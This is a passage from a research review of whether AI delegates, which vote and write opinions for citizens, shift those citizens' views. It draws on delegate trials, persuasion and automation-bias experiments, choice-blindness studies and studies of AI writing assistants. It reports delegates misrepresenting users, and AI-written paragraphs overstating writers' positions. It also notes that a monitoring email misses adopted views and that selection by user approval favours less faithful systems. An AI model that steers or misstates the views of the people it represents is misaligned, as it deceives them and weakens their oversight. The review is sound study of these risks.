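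Hall also built a delegate for an organization, ISS, one of the two firms that dominate voting advice to large investors. A model given ISS's principles agreed with the firm's actual recommendations more than 90% of the time on 35 real proposals. ISS had issued those recommendations without seeing the model's answers, so the model could not have influenced them. The agreement rate is still probably too high, because small changes in the instructions altered it noticeably and Hall was looking for a version that worked. A firm that applies the same principles to thousands of proposals should also be easier to predict than a student with no settled view.

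The Stanford students did not accept everything their delegates did. A week after the test, the class placed the delegates in a simulated legislature, where they could trade votes for tokens. One student watched hers vote against every one of her preferences, and another saw hers switch sides on the proposal she cared about most. Both thought their delegates had gone wrong. A third student said his delegate reflected his actual preferences when it sold its vote on the proposal he cared about least and used the tokens elsewhere. These are anecdotes, but they fit the idea that people resist a delegate's influence on issues where they hold a clear view and are more open to it where they don't.

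### Users who rarely come back

In classrooms and interviews, people have to look at what their delegate said, but users of Habermolt, the public website on which Maria's case was modelled, look only if they choose to. A delegate there joins open discussions at an interval the user sets and writes opinions from memory. By May 2026, Low and colleagues had counted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions on the site.

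On a measure of text similarity where 1 means nearly the same meaning, pairs of opinions that delegates wrote from memory in the same discussion averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive, and delegates that users ran on their own choice of model scored 0.747. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. If delegates do lean towards a common default, and some citizens adopt what their delegate wrote, this induced agreement will make those citizens' views more alike, and the rising match rate will hide the loss of variety.

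We don't know whether Habermolt's users adopt their delegates' opinions, because the platform doesn't record users' views before they read the delegate's opinion or ask for them afterwards. As the first section noted, few users ever revise a delegate's opinion, and some of those who don't may have been persuaded by it.

The few corrections that users explained tend to adjust the delegate's position rather than reverse it. One user changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", and another softened "always" to "generally". Several asked the delegate to mention a second option alongside the one it had chosen. The delegates may have been nearly right and only overstated the case, or users may have taken the delegate's text as their starting point and moved only a little from it, as people did with the displayed film ratings. In 3 of 12 such exchanges, the user gave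 up without saving a new version. One of these users had objected that Soviet central planning failed, and the delegate accepted the point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of a world government.

Low and colleagues suggest separating delegates' mistakes from changes of mind by asking users who revise an opinion to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". This would be easy to add and would make the delegate's memory more accurate, but it would miss almost all induced agreement, because users who have adopted the delegate's view have nothing to correct and will never see the question.

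The weekly email has a similar weakness, because the language model that looks for likely misrepresentations checks each action against the delegate's memory. Once Maria's adopted view on fraud is in that memory, later votes that follow from it appear consistent with her views, so the email is less likely to draw her attention to them.

Low and colleagues leave open whether AI delegates change the views of the people they represent. A user might change their mind after reading a summary of the delegate's work, after reading something elsewhere, or as time passes. They say no existing platform, including theirs, can tell which of these caused a change. They would welcome some of this change, because deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences as well as count them.

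### The comparison that is missing

To measure the adoption rate, researchers need to know what people thought before and after they learned the delegate's position, and how much similar people changed their views without learning it. Each trial provides some of this information.

| Trial | People | Own answer before exposure | Same question after exposure | Comparison group without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
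| Anthis and colleagues | 746 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hall, Fleming and Mayhew | 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Fell | 12 | Yes | Only as comments in an interview | No |
| Low and colleagues | 91 | No | No | No |

None of the trials had a control group that answered the same questions twice without seeing a delegate's position. None checked weeks later whether an adopted view had lasted, or showed people a delegate's vote without its reasons. The stakes were low in all of them, which could have skewed the results in either direction. Low and Duys found that people don't bother to check their delegate when the outcome changes nothing, and they doubt that a laboratory can make people care enough.

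The missing comparison would not require an unusually large trial. Suppose 746 people, as many as Anthis and colleagues had, answered a yes-or-no question, and a randomly chosen half saw their delegate's vote first. If delegates matched 60% of the unexposed half and the adoption rate were 30%, they would match 72% of the exposed half. That gap is about three and a half times its standard error, so one question would probably be enough to detect it. At an adoption rate of 10%, the gap would be four points, barely more than its standard error, so researchers would need several questions per person or several thousand people.

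## Do people adopt a position because a representative or a machine has taken it?

Suppose Maria's email had reported only that her delegate voted yes, without mentioning unpunished fraud. If she then came to favor yes, she would be deferring to the vote, because the email gave her no argument. Landes, Francis and Everett warn in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that deferring to a language model can hinder a person's understanding, while being convinced by its reasons can support it.

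None of the delegate trials tested this. The closest evidence comes from studies of voters who learned where their politicians stood, and of people who answered a question and then saw an AI system's answer to it.

### Letters from eight legislators

Voters tend to share the positions of the politicians they support, but they may have chosen politicians who already agreed with them. Speeches and debates also mix positions with arguments, so it is hard to tell which changed a voter's mind. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, avoided both problems by working with eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state, who randomly varied what they wrote to their constituents.

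For each legislator, the researchers chose four positions that the legislator was actively pursuing and that, according to pilot surveys, had little support in the district. The issues included the minimum wage, marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. The researchers then asked voters for their views in a telephone survey and excluded the 5% or so who already agreed with their legislator on all four issues. Everyone else could receive a letter only about an issue on which they disagreed or had no opinion. The legislators' offices sent the letters on official letterhead. A week after the letters arrived, the researchers asked for the voters' views again in a second telephone survey, which was presented as unrelated.

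The first study, in 2013, involved one legislator and 1,146 voters. A randomly chosen half received a letter that stated his position and gave short arguments for it, and the other half received nothing. The researchers scored agreement with the legislator as 1, indecision as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. Among the 395 people they reached again, the letter raised the average score by 0.063 and the share who agreed by 6.5 percentage points.

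The arguments could have caused that shift, so the second study, in 2014, compared three versions of letters from seven other legislators on 17 issues. The control version introduced the legislator and took no position. The short version added the legislator's position and little more than an assurance that the policy would help residents. The long version made a detailed case. One legislator, for example, supported a state pension plan open to all workers. The short version of that letter made only general remarks about the importance of support in retirement. The long version explained that the existing fund for government workers was solvent, that other states had copied it, and that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement assets.

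The short letter raised the agreement score by 0.039, which was statistically significant, and the long one by 0.022, which was not. The difference could easily be chance, so the reasons in the long letter probably did no harm, but they didn't visibly help either. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the long letter's effect could have been larger by about 0.015 at most. Broockman and Butler point out that some voters may have skipped the arguments, but they still moved after reading little more than the position.

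The short letter reduced disagreement by 7.1 points, while the share who agreed rose by only 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The letter therefore made some opponents unsure. A platform that counts only matches would not record that change.

Voters did not seem to resent being told of a position they opposed. In the second study, those who had disagreed with their legislator gave the legislator no worse a rating after a letter stating the position than after the control letter. The data rule out a drop of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If citizens react to delegates the same way, high approval of a delegate would not show that it votes as they would.

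These effects are small, but a letter is easy to ignore. In the first study, just over half of the people who were sent one remembered getting mail from the legislator that year, compared with 20% of those who were sent nothing. If the letter influenced only the additional 30% or so, it led roughly 22% of them to agree with the legislator. That estimate is very uncertain (the plausible range is 2% to 41%), and it is too high if some people were influenced by the letter and then forgot it. Still, citizens who open an email about their own vote may be more like the people who remembered the letter than like everyone on a mailing list.

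All eight legislators belonged to one party in one state. The researchers re-interviewed only 33% of the voters in the first study and 41% in the second, and those they reached tended to be older. It is also unclear why voters adopted their legislators' positions. Only 20% of the control group in the second study had heard of their legislator, so personal loyalty can't explain much. Broockman and Butler suggest that voters may assume elected officials know more about the issues, or may trust authority figures in general.

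*Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion* (Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues, 2015) found larger shifts when people met their representatives in online town halls. Twelve members of the House of Representatives held 19 small sessions on immigration in 2006, and Senator Carl Levin discussed the treatment of terrorism suspects with 175 people in 2008. The researchers compared people randomly invited to a session with others who received the same background reading but no invitation.

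A week later, attending a session had moved people 0.144 points towards their House member's position on a path to citizenship, on a scale from 0 to 1. On waterboarding, it had moved them 0.092 points towards Levin's position, a borderline significant result. Their views did not change significantly on related questions that the sessions hardly covered, such as how many legal immigrants to admit. Attending also made people trust the politician more, but this trust evidently didn't lead them to adopt positions they hadn't heard.

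The politicians gave their positions and their reasons together, so the town-hall results don't separate the effect of the position from the effect of the reasons. The participants had also volunteered and were paid. The town-hall and letter results differ partly because the town-hall figures cover only people who attended, while the letter figures include people who may never have opened the envelope.

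### Following a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Maria would make the first error if she endorsed a vote because her delegate had cast it, when she would otherwise have rejected it. She would make the second if she overlooked a bad vote because the weekly email hadn't listed it as doubtful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on aviation found both errors long before language models existed, but the recent experiments described here measure only the first.

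Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether an AI system's answer can sway people without any reasons. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then received AI advice on five of them. The last of the five was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the advice on it was always wrong. Some students saw only one line saying that the other answer was correct, and 17% of them switched. The researchers estimated from the students' stated confidence that about 3% would have switched by chance. When the AI system could argue its case in a conversation, 42% switched. Its arguments made a large difference, unlike the legislators' reasons, but the single line still changed the answer of about one student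 in seven, after subtracting the switches expected by chance.

The assistant's track record mattered only when students learned the right answer after each question. With that feedback, the single line moved 25% of students if the assistant had answered all four earlier questions correctly and 6% if it had answered them all incorrectly. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Citizens get no such feedback on a question like Maria's, because nobody can look up whether AI assistants should report fraud.

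Students were also more likely to switch answers when they had been less confident. In two of the other experiments, the AI system argued against the answer each student was least sure of. In these experiments, 79% of students switched when they received feedback and about 89% switched when they did not, although roughly 40% might have switched by chance.

Many people will have no opinion on a new rule for AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how access to AI affects people in that position. They asked about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult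 it. In a replication, the rate fell from 44% to 3%.

In another experiment people saw the advice without asking for it, as they might see a delegate's vote in an email, and "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one raised that share only to 7%. Where the researchers also measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 points when AI was available, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. A citizen who adopts a delegate's position may therefore hold it with some conviction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people, in which faulty AI advice made people worse at reasoning puzzles but consulting the AI made them more confident.

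All these questions have correct answers, which a machine might well know, but moral questions are closer to what delegates vote on. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma, whoever gives it. Detailed reasons made no visible difference in the legislators' letters either.

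### Experiments in which people resisted

Some studies find much less deference. Kahn and colleagues asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and let them revise their answer. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. When the AI system was wrong and participants could have checked the picture against a guide, the public followed the system's advice an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%.

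The paper's headline rates are lower still, 9% and 3.9%, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. The paper also reports that the public rejected correct advice in 45% of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change, so it probably overstates the public's distrust of the system. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

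In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI support. They dropped a correct judgment because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected their own mistake in another 29. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. The four that found none all gave experts tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake in the task and little knowledge of it.

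Citizens could resemble either group. Maria is the expert on her own view of employers who read private messages, so she would probably notice if her delegate got it wrong. She has no such expertise on AI assistants and fraud, and as one voter among thousands, she has little reason to check.

### When the machine's bias becomes one's own

People may also absorb a machine's general tendency and apply it to questions where they haven't seen its answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants 12 faces for half a second and asked whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "sad" half the time. One group answered "sad" 53% of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers output "sad" 65% of the time.

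The system exaggerated a slight tendency in the answers it was trained on because those answers were otherwise inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight tendency, it labelled every image "sad". This experiment used a small image classifier, so it doesn't show that a delegate's language model would do the same.

Fifty new participants then judged a series of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the AI system's answer without any reasons, and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the system disagreed with them. Participants who saw another person's answers changed theirs after 11.3% of disagreements, and those who saw nobody else's answers changed theirs 4% of the time. Much of the difference came from whether participants thought the answers were an AI system's. They changed their own after 31.8% of disagreements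 when the researchers falsely labelled human answers as an AI system's, but after only 16.8% when the AI system's answers were labelled as human.

The participants' first answers changed too, even though they gave each one before seeing the AI system's. They called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad before they used the system, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such change. A delegate's earlier votes could influence Maria's later answers in the same way.

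In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their own estimates rose after they worked with an algorithm that guessed too high, and became more accurate after they worked with an accurate one. The two effects were equally large, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Citizens may likewise fail to notice when a bad delegate has influenced them.

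Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect on a social judgment. Participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward, though nobody had advised them whom to choose. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The researchers don't know how long these effects last.

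### What carries over to a delegate

If citizens reacted to a delegate's vote as the participants in these experiments reacted to a position, a match rate of 60% would rise to between 62% and 72%. The figures in the table exclude people who would have changed their answer anyway, and are calculated as if everyone who already agreed continued to agree.

| Experiment | Subject | First answer | Extra share who adopted the position | Match rate, from 60% |
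|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Butler, letter with short arguments | State policy | Opposed or undecided | 6.5% | 62.6% |
| Broockman and Butler, letter with little justification | State policy | Opposed or undecided | 4.5% (could be chance) | 61.8% |
| Jones and colleagues, single line | Mostly science and logic | Correct and confident | 14% | 65.7% |
| Glickman and Sharot, AI system's answer | Faces | Opposite to the AI system's | 29% | 71.5% |

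The two political results are the lowest, perhaps because people hold political views more firmly, or because many never read the letter. These two results are also the only ones measured a week after exposure.

People may defer less to a delegate because it has no authority on the question. A legislator may know more about pensions than a voter, and a machine may know more physics than a student, so following them can be sensible. A delegate's vote is only supposed to reflect what Maria thinks, so it gives her no evidence that reporting fraud is a good policy. She might follow it anyway if she thinks of her delegate as a clever adviser. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning ability were more likely to accept its advice.

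But Maria could also find the delegate harder to contradict because it speaks in her name. A voter who disagrees with a legislator knows which opinion is their own, whereas Maria has to know her view well enough to see that the delegate got it wrong. If she has never thought about the question, she may assume the vote follows from things she said earlier. Experiments that gave people false reports of their own answers test this more directly.

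A delegate's vote also stands unless the citizen overrides it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people fail to correct such mistakes more often when the automation is consistently accurate. Citizens could therefore trust a delegate too much on new issues because it is nearly always right about familiar ones.

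Distrust of machines might limit these effects. In four studies with more than 2,600 people, participants trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. But lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less influence. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff had people decide moral dilemmas, gave them advice and let them decide again. They changed their decisions considerably more often when the advice opposed them, and whether the advice came from an AI system or a person made little difference.

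Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. They also find little evidence so far that people let AI settle important decisions with hardly any checking, because most studies rely on what people say they do or intend to do.

The most useful question for delegates is whether people with no opinion adopt a position stated without reasons more readily than people who oppose it. The experiments on film details and science questions suggest that they do, but those questions had right answers. The legislators' letters dealt with real political issues and went both to voters with no opinion and to voters who disagreed, but Broockman and Butler leave open which constituents were most likely to adopt the legislator's position.

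## Do people accept words written in their name as their own view?

Unlike a legislator's letter, Maria's email presents an opinion as her own. Psychologists have studied a more extreme version of this by giving people false reports of their own answers. Many people don't notice the change, a failure known as choice blindness, and go on to defend an answer they never gave. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes the first such experiment, from 2005. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the one they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Participants often accepted it and explained why they had preferred it.

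### Swedish voters and their altered answers

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried the same trick on political opinions shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They asked people in Malmö and Lund how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing blocs, such as petrol taxes and unemployment insurance. While each person filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed a second one that favoured the other bloc, then stuck it over the original answers. The researchers did this to 113 people and left another 47 people's answers unchanged.

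On average, the researchers altered 6.8 of a person's 12 answers and asked the person to explain four of the altered ones. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 47% of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected the researchers. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at noticing the changes.

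The experimenter and participant then added up the answers together. For 92% of participants, the total favoured the bloc they had not meant to vote for or, if they were undecided, the one their real answers had counted against. All of these participants accepted the total as their own.

When the researchers asked again about the coming election, participants with altered forms had moved an average of 16 points towards the false result on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in the control group. The paper's figure of 48% open to changing sides includes people who were undecided from the start. Ten percent switched blocs, and 19% went from supporting a bloc to being undecided. That is still a large change after a short conversation in which all the arguments came from the participants themselves, many of whom were well informed.

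Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight afterwards, so they could not find out whether the new views would have lasted.

### What remained a week later

Strandberg and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 participants, most of them young adults. Each person rated 12 political statements on a tablet. The tablet then displayed four of the ratings again, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out the displayed rating and say what it meant, while the others also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone could change a rating by pressing a button. The researchers waited a week before telling participants that some ratings had been altered.

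Participants corrected 48% of the altered ratings in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The table shows how many of these later ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer. The figures for all altered ratings are calculated from the two rows above them.

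| Ratings on the opposite side | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted the change | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| All altered ratings | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

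The first row exaggerates the effect of the false feedback. People were more likely to accept an altered rating if they had been unsure of their original answer, and unsure opinions may change more easily anyway. Comparing all the altered ratings with the unaltered ones is safer, because the software chose at random which to alter. On that comparison, the false feedback moved an extra 32% and 23% of answers across the middle of the scale within minutes, and 14% and 10% were still there a week later. If a delegate's position had the same lasting effect on citizens who would otherwise disagree with it, a match rate of 60% would rise to between 64% and 66%.

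Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people's views change more when they give reasons for a false answer. When people accepted an altered rating and had to explain it, their view moved by about 30 points out of 100 within minutes and was still about 20 points from the original after a week. When they only read the rating aloud, their view moved by about 20 points and was about 10 points from the original after a week.

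This comparison is weaker, though, because people who had to explain their ratings also corrected more of the false ones (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), so the false ratings they still accepted may have concerned the opinions they cared about least. Across all altered ratings, having to explain made no statistically significant difference in either experiment. People who talked for longer in support of a false rating didn't shift further, either. Explaining may well help to fix a view in place, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

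Among people who corrected a false rating, those who had spent longer on it ended up with views slightly closer to it. The researchers had the impression that some of them had begun to argue for the false position before rejecting it. This could be a problem for platforms that rely on corrections, because a citizen who spends ten minutes trying to make sense of her delegate's vote before overriding it may still move slightly toward that vote.

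### Voters who kept their candidate

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish study before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, three trained magicians altered the answers of 56 people, who noticed 40% of the alterations they discussed. Nobody who had chosen a candidate switched to the other one. If one voter in ten had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, the chance of finding no switches among 50 people would be less than 1%.

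The researchers also ran the study online, and 3,106 people completed it. The website showed each person four of their answers again, but for most participants it had moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Participants left 55% of the altered answers unchanged. The site then told them that a complex algorithm had found that their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they didn't intend to vote for. The message used terms such as "machine learning" to make it sound authoritative. Of the participants with altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

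Hardly any of the thousands of people given a machine's account of what they really thought followed it, which is encouraging for anyone worried about delegates, but these people already had a candidate. In the street experiment, people who stayed with their candidate spoke of strong feelings against the other party or argued that the questions had missed what mattered to them. About half of the Swedes who were unmoved by their false score cited their ideology or past votes. Few people have a comparable loyalty on whether AI assistants should report fraud, so Maria's question is more like the single issues on which Argentines accepted false answers about half the time.

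Even when participants let an altered answer stand, they were less confident in it, averaging 74 out of 100 compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues suggest that people detect the deception without being aware of it. A simpler possibility is that people are less comfortable with a view that isn't theirs, whether or not they can say why.

An American experiment shows that people can also defend a position without adopting it. Before the 2016 presidential election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020) asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and diplomacy. They then secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% justified an overall score that described them as open-minded.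 One who had strongly favoured Trump explained that he didn't really stand for either candidate. Yet when asked how competent each candidate was, participants with altered forms rated the two as far apart as those with unaltered forms did. If Maria approves of her delegate's vote in the same way, she might explain convincingly why it was right to vote yes and still vote no herself.

### Why would people believe it?

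Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues favour an explanation from self-perception theory, which dates from the 1960s. According to this theory, people often work out their own opinions the same way they work out other people's, from what they have said and done. Someone who believes they agreed with a policy ten minutes ago will infer that they support it.

A participant who accepts a false rating then has two pieces of evidence about their opinion, a memory of the original answer and the answer on the screen. Let x be the original rating, y the displayed one and w the weight the person gives to the display. The next rating should be about

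(1 − w)x + wy.

Within minutes, people who had accepted a false rating moved about half of the way towards it on average. This is roughly what would happen if they trusted the false rating as much as their original answer, since someone who first answered 75 and then saw 25 would answer 50. A week later they had moved part of the way back, perhaps because they remembered the false rating less well or because their other opinions and their friends influenced them.

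On this account, participants were being reasonable, because a record of one's own answer is normally good evidence of what one thinks, and they had no reason to suspect a forgery. But the experiments can't rule out other explanations. People might want to stay consistent with a view they have just defended in front of a stranger, or might find the arguments they came up with persuasive.

Maria might accept her delegate's vote as her own view, since she has no original answer to remember that could conflict with it. The email reports only a prediction of what she would say, though, which is weaker evidence than a record of what she did say. But the email also gives a reason she does believe, that fraud too often goes unpunished, and this could make the vote seem to be hers too.

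A prediction can also come to look like a record over time. If the platform stores Maria's predicted agreement in her delegate's memory and shows it to her six months later, it will look like a record of her own opinion, much as the altered forms did to the participants.

### Writing with an AI system's suggestions

Many people already let AI systems suggest words that they then send as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that argued for one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinion they gave in a survey afterwards.

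Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardized tests in schools. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time, all in favour of testing, which they could insert by pressing a key. A third read a list of the AI system's arguments before writing alone. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the system's position than people who wrote without help. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

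The second comparison matters for designing delegates. Maria's email resembles the list because she only reads it, while correcting a delegate's draft is more like writing with suggestions. If working on a text influences people more than reading it does, citizens who edit their delegate's statement could absorb more of its position than those who only read it. Nobody has tested this with delegates.

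In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers measured opinions weeks in advance and used four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. People who wrote with the system's suggestions again moved towards its position, while those who wrote without them did not. Telling people about the bias, either before they started or immediately after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

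The shift also appeared among the participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30% of the total. This fits poorly with the idea that people infer their opinion from what they have written, unless the suggestions also changed the words they typed themselves. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the experiments to identify the cause. The biased arguments might have been fresher in people's minds when they answered the survey. It is also unknown whether the shift lasts. The researchers had instructed the assistant to take one side, whereas a delegate that tries to represent its citizen honestly would push less consistently in one direction.

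### "Do I agree with this?"

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, replaying each person's session so they could explain what they had been thinking. Several said that a suggestion had appeared while they were starting to form an idea and had taken over their attention. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought themselves.

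Many participants kept a suggestion if it didn't contradict anything they believed, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Others admired the prose and took it as a sign of expertise, and two eventually accepted suggestions without reading them to the end.

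After accepting a suggestion, people often made it more personal. They shortened it, swapped in words they used more often, or added an example from their own life. One person removed "overall" from a sentence saying that social media was, overall, good for society, because he was unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, but he kept the claim that it was good for society. Habermolt's users similarly softened "always" to "generally" and left their delegate's conclusion in place.

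Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything. One acknowledged that she had moved away from her initial neutral position but was comfortable with that because she could have reversed it. Another said the system hadn't influenced him, because he had rejected some of its suggestions. But neither had chosen which ideas the system suggested.

Records of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues support these accounts. People who wrote with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected. Seeing suggestions on a topic made people more likely to write about it, even after accounting for suggested text they inserted directly. On average, participants took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner,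 because they spent much of the time reading and judging suggestions.

Three of the 19, however, found the assistant intrusive. One of them disagreed with it so consistently that he began arguing against it, though the assistant had still picked the subject of the argument.

Citizens asked to approve a delegate's vote are also being asked whether they agree with something already written. The interviews suggest that a yes may mean only that the citizen sees nothing wrong with it. Maria could honestly approve her delegate's case for reporting fraud, but she could just as honestly approve a case for protecting private messages if the delegate had sent her that instead.

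### Paragraphs that people prefer to their own

The largest study of how people judge text written for them is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and the one they had written themselves.

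Participants edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They had already written their own, so they weren't just avoiding effort. In about half of the cases where they chose the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They thought the writers of the AI versions were more confident, better informed, friendlier and less angry, but also more extreme in their political views, by 4.5 points out of 100. Most participants had said they didn't want an AI system to make them look more extreme, yet this comparison includes only the AI versions that participants had not rejected in favour of their own. The AI versions also gave readers a less accurate impression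 of the writers, judged against what the writers had said about themselves.

The distortion was greatest when the model had little to work from. Averaged across 20 qualities that readers rated, it was about 10 points when the model had seen only the rating or the list of reasons, and about 5 or 6 points when it had seen the person's full paragraph. A delegate writing from memory on a new question has even less to work from, since its citizen may never have said anything about the subject.

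Röttger and colleagues then tested three notices as remedies in an experiment with 669 new writers. One said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, another said that it tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, and the third said both. The notices appeared before people edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the versions. None had a reliable effect on how often people edited the AI version or preferred it. Either the writers didn't think the warning applied to the paragraph in front of them, or they accepted some exaggeration in return for better prose.

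The other two remedies, tested in an experiment with 769 writers, changed the text itself. Telling the model to preserve the person's position reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The second remedy cut the original 7.4 points by more than half, to 3.4. The researchers trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict, from the list of reasons alone, how extreme they would find the person's own paragraph. The system then wrote several versions and picked the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the person's own paragraph.

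It also reduced how often people preferred the AI paragraph, from 59% of cases to 49%. The drop is probably because the more faithful versions also seemed less clear, confident and knowledgeable. Readers tend to see more of these qualities in paragraphs they find more extreme. Developers who chose between the two systems by user approval would have kept the one that misrepresented its users more.

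Such misrepresentation can also affect other people. In a game with real money, 802 readers entrusted an average of 1.6 pence more, out of 20, to the supposed author of an AI-assisted paragraph than to the author of an unassisted one. In another experiment, 7,996 readers moved 1.4 points further, on a 100-point scale, towards the position of AI-assisted paragraphs than towards that of unassisted ones. Both effects were larger where the AI system had changed readers' impression of the writer the most. If citizens read one another's statements, a delegate that overstates Maria's view might therefore persuade both her and her neighbours.

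### How much an approval is worth

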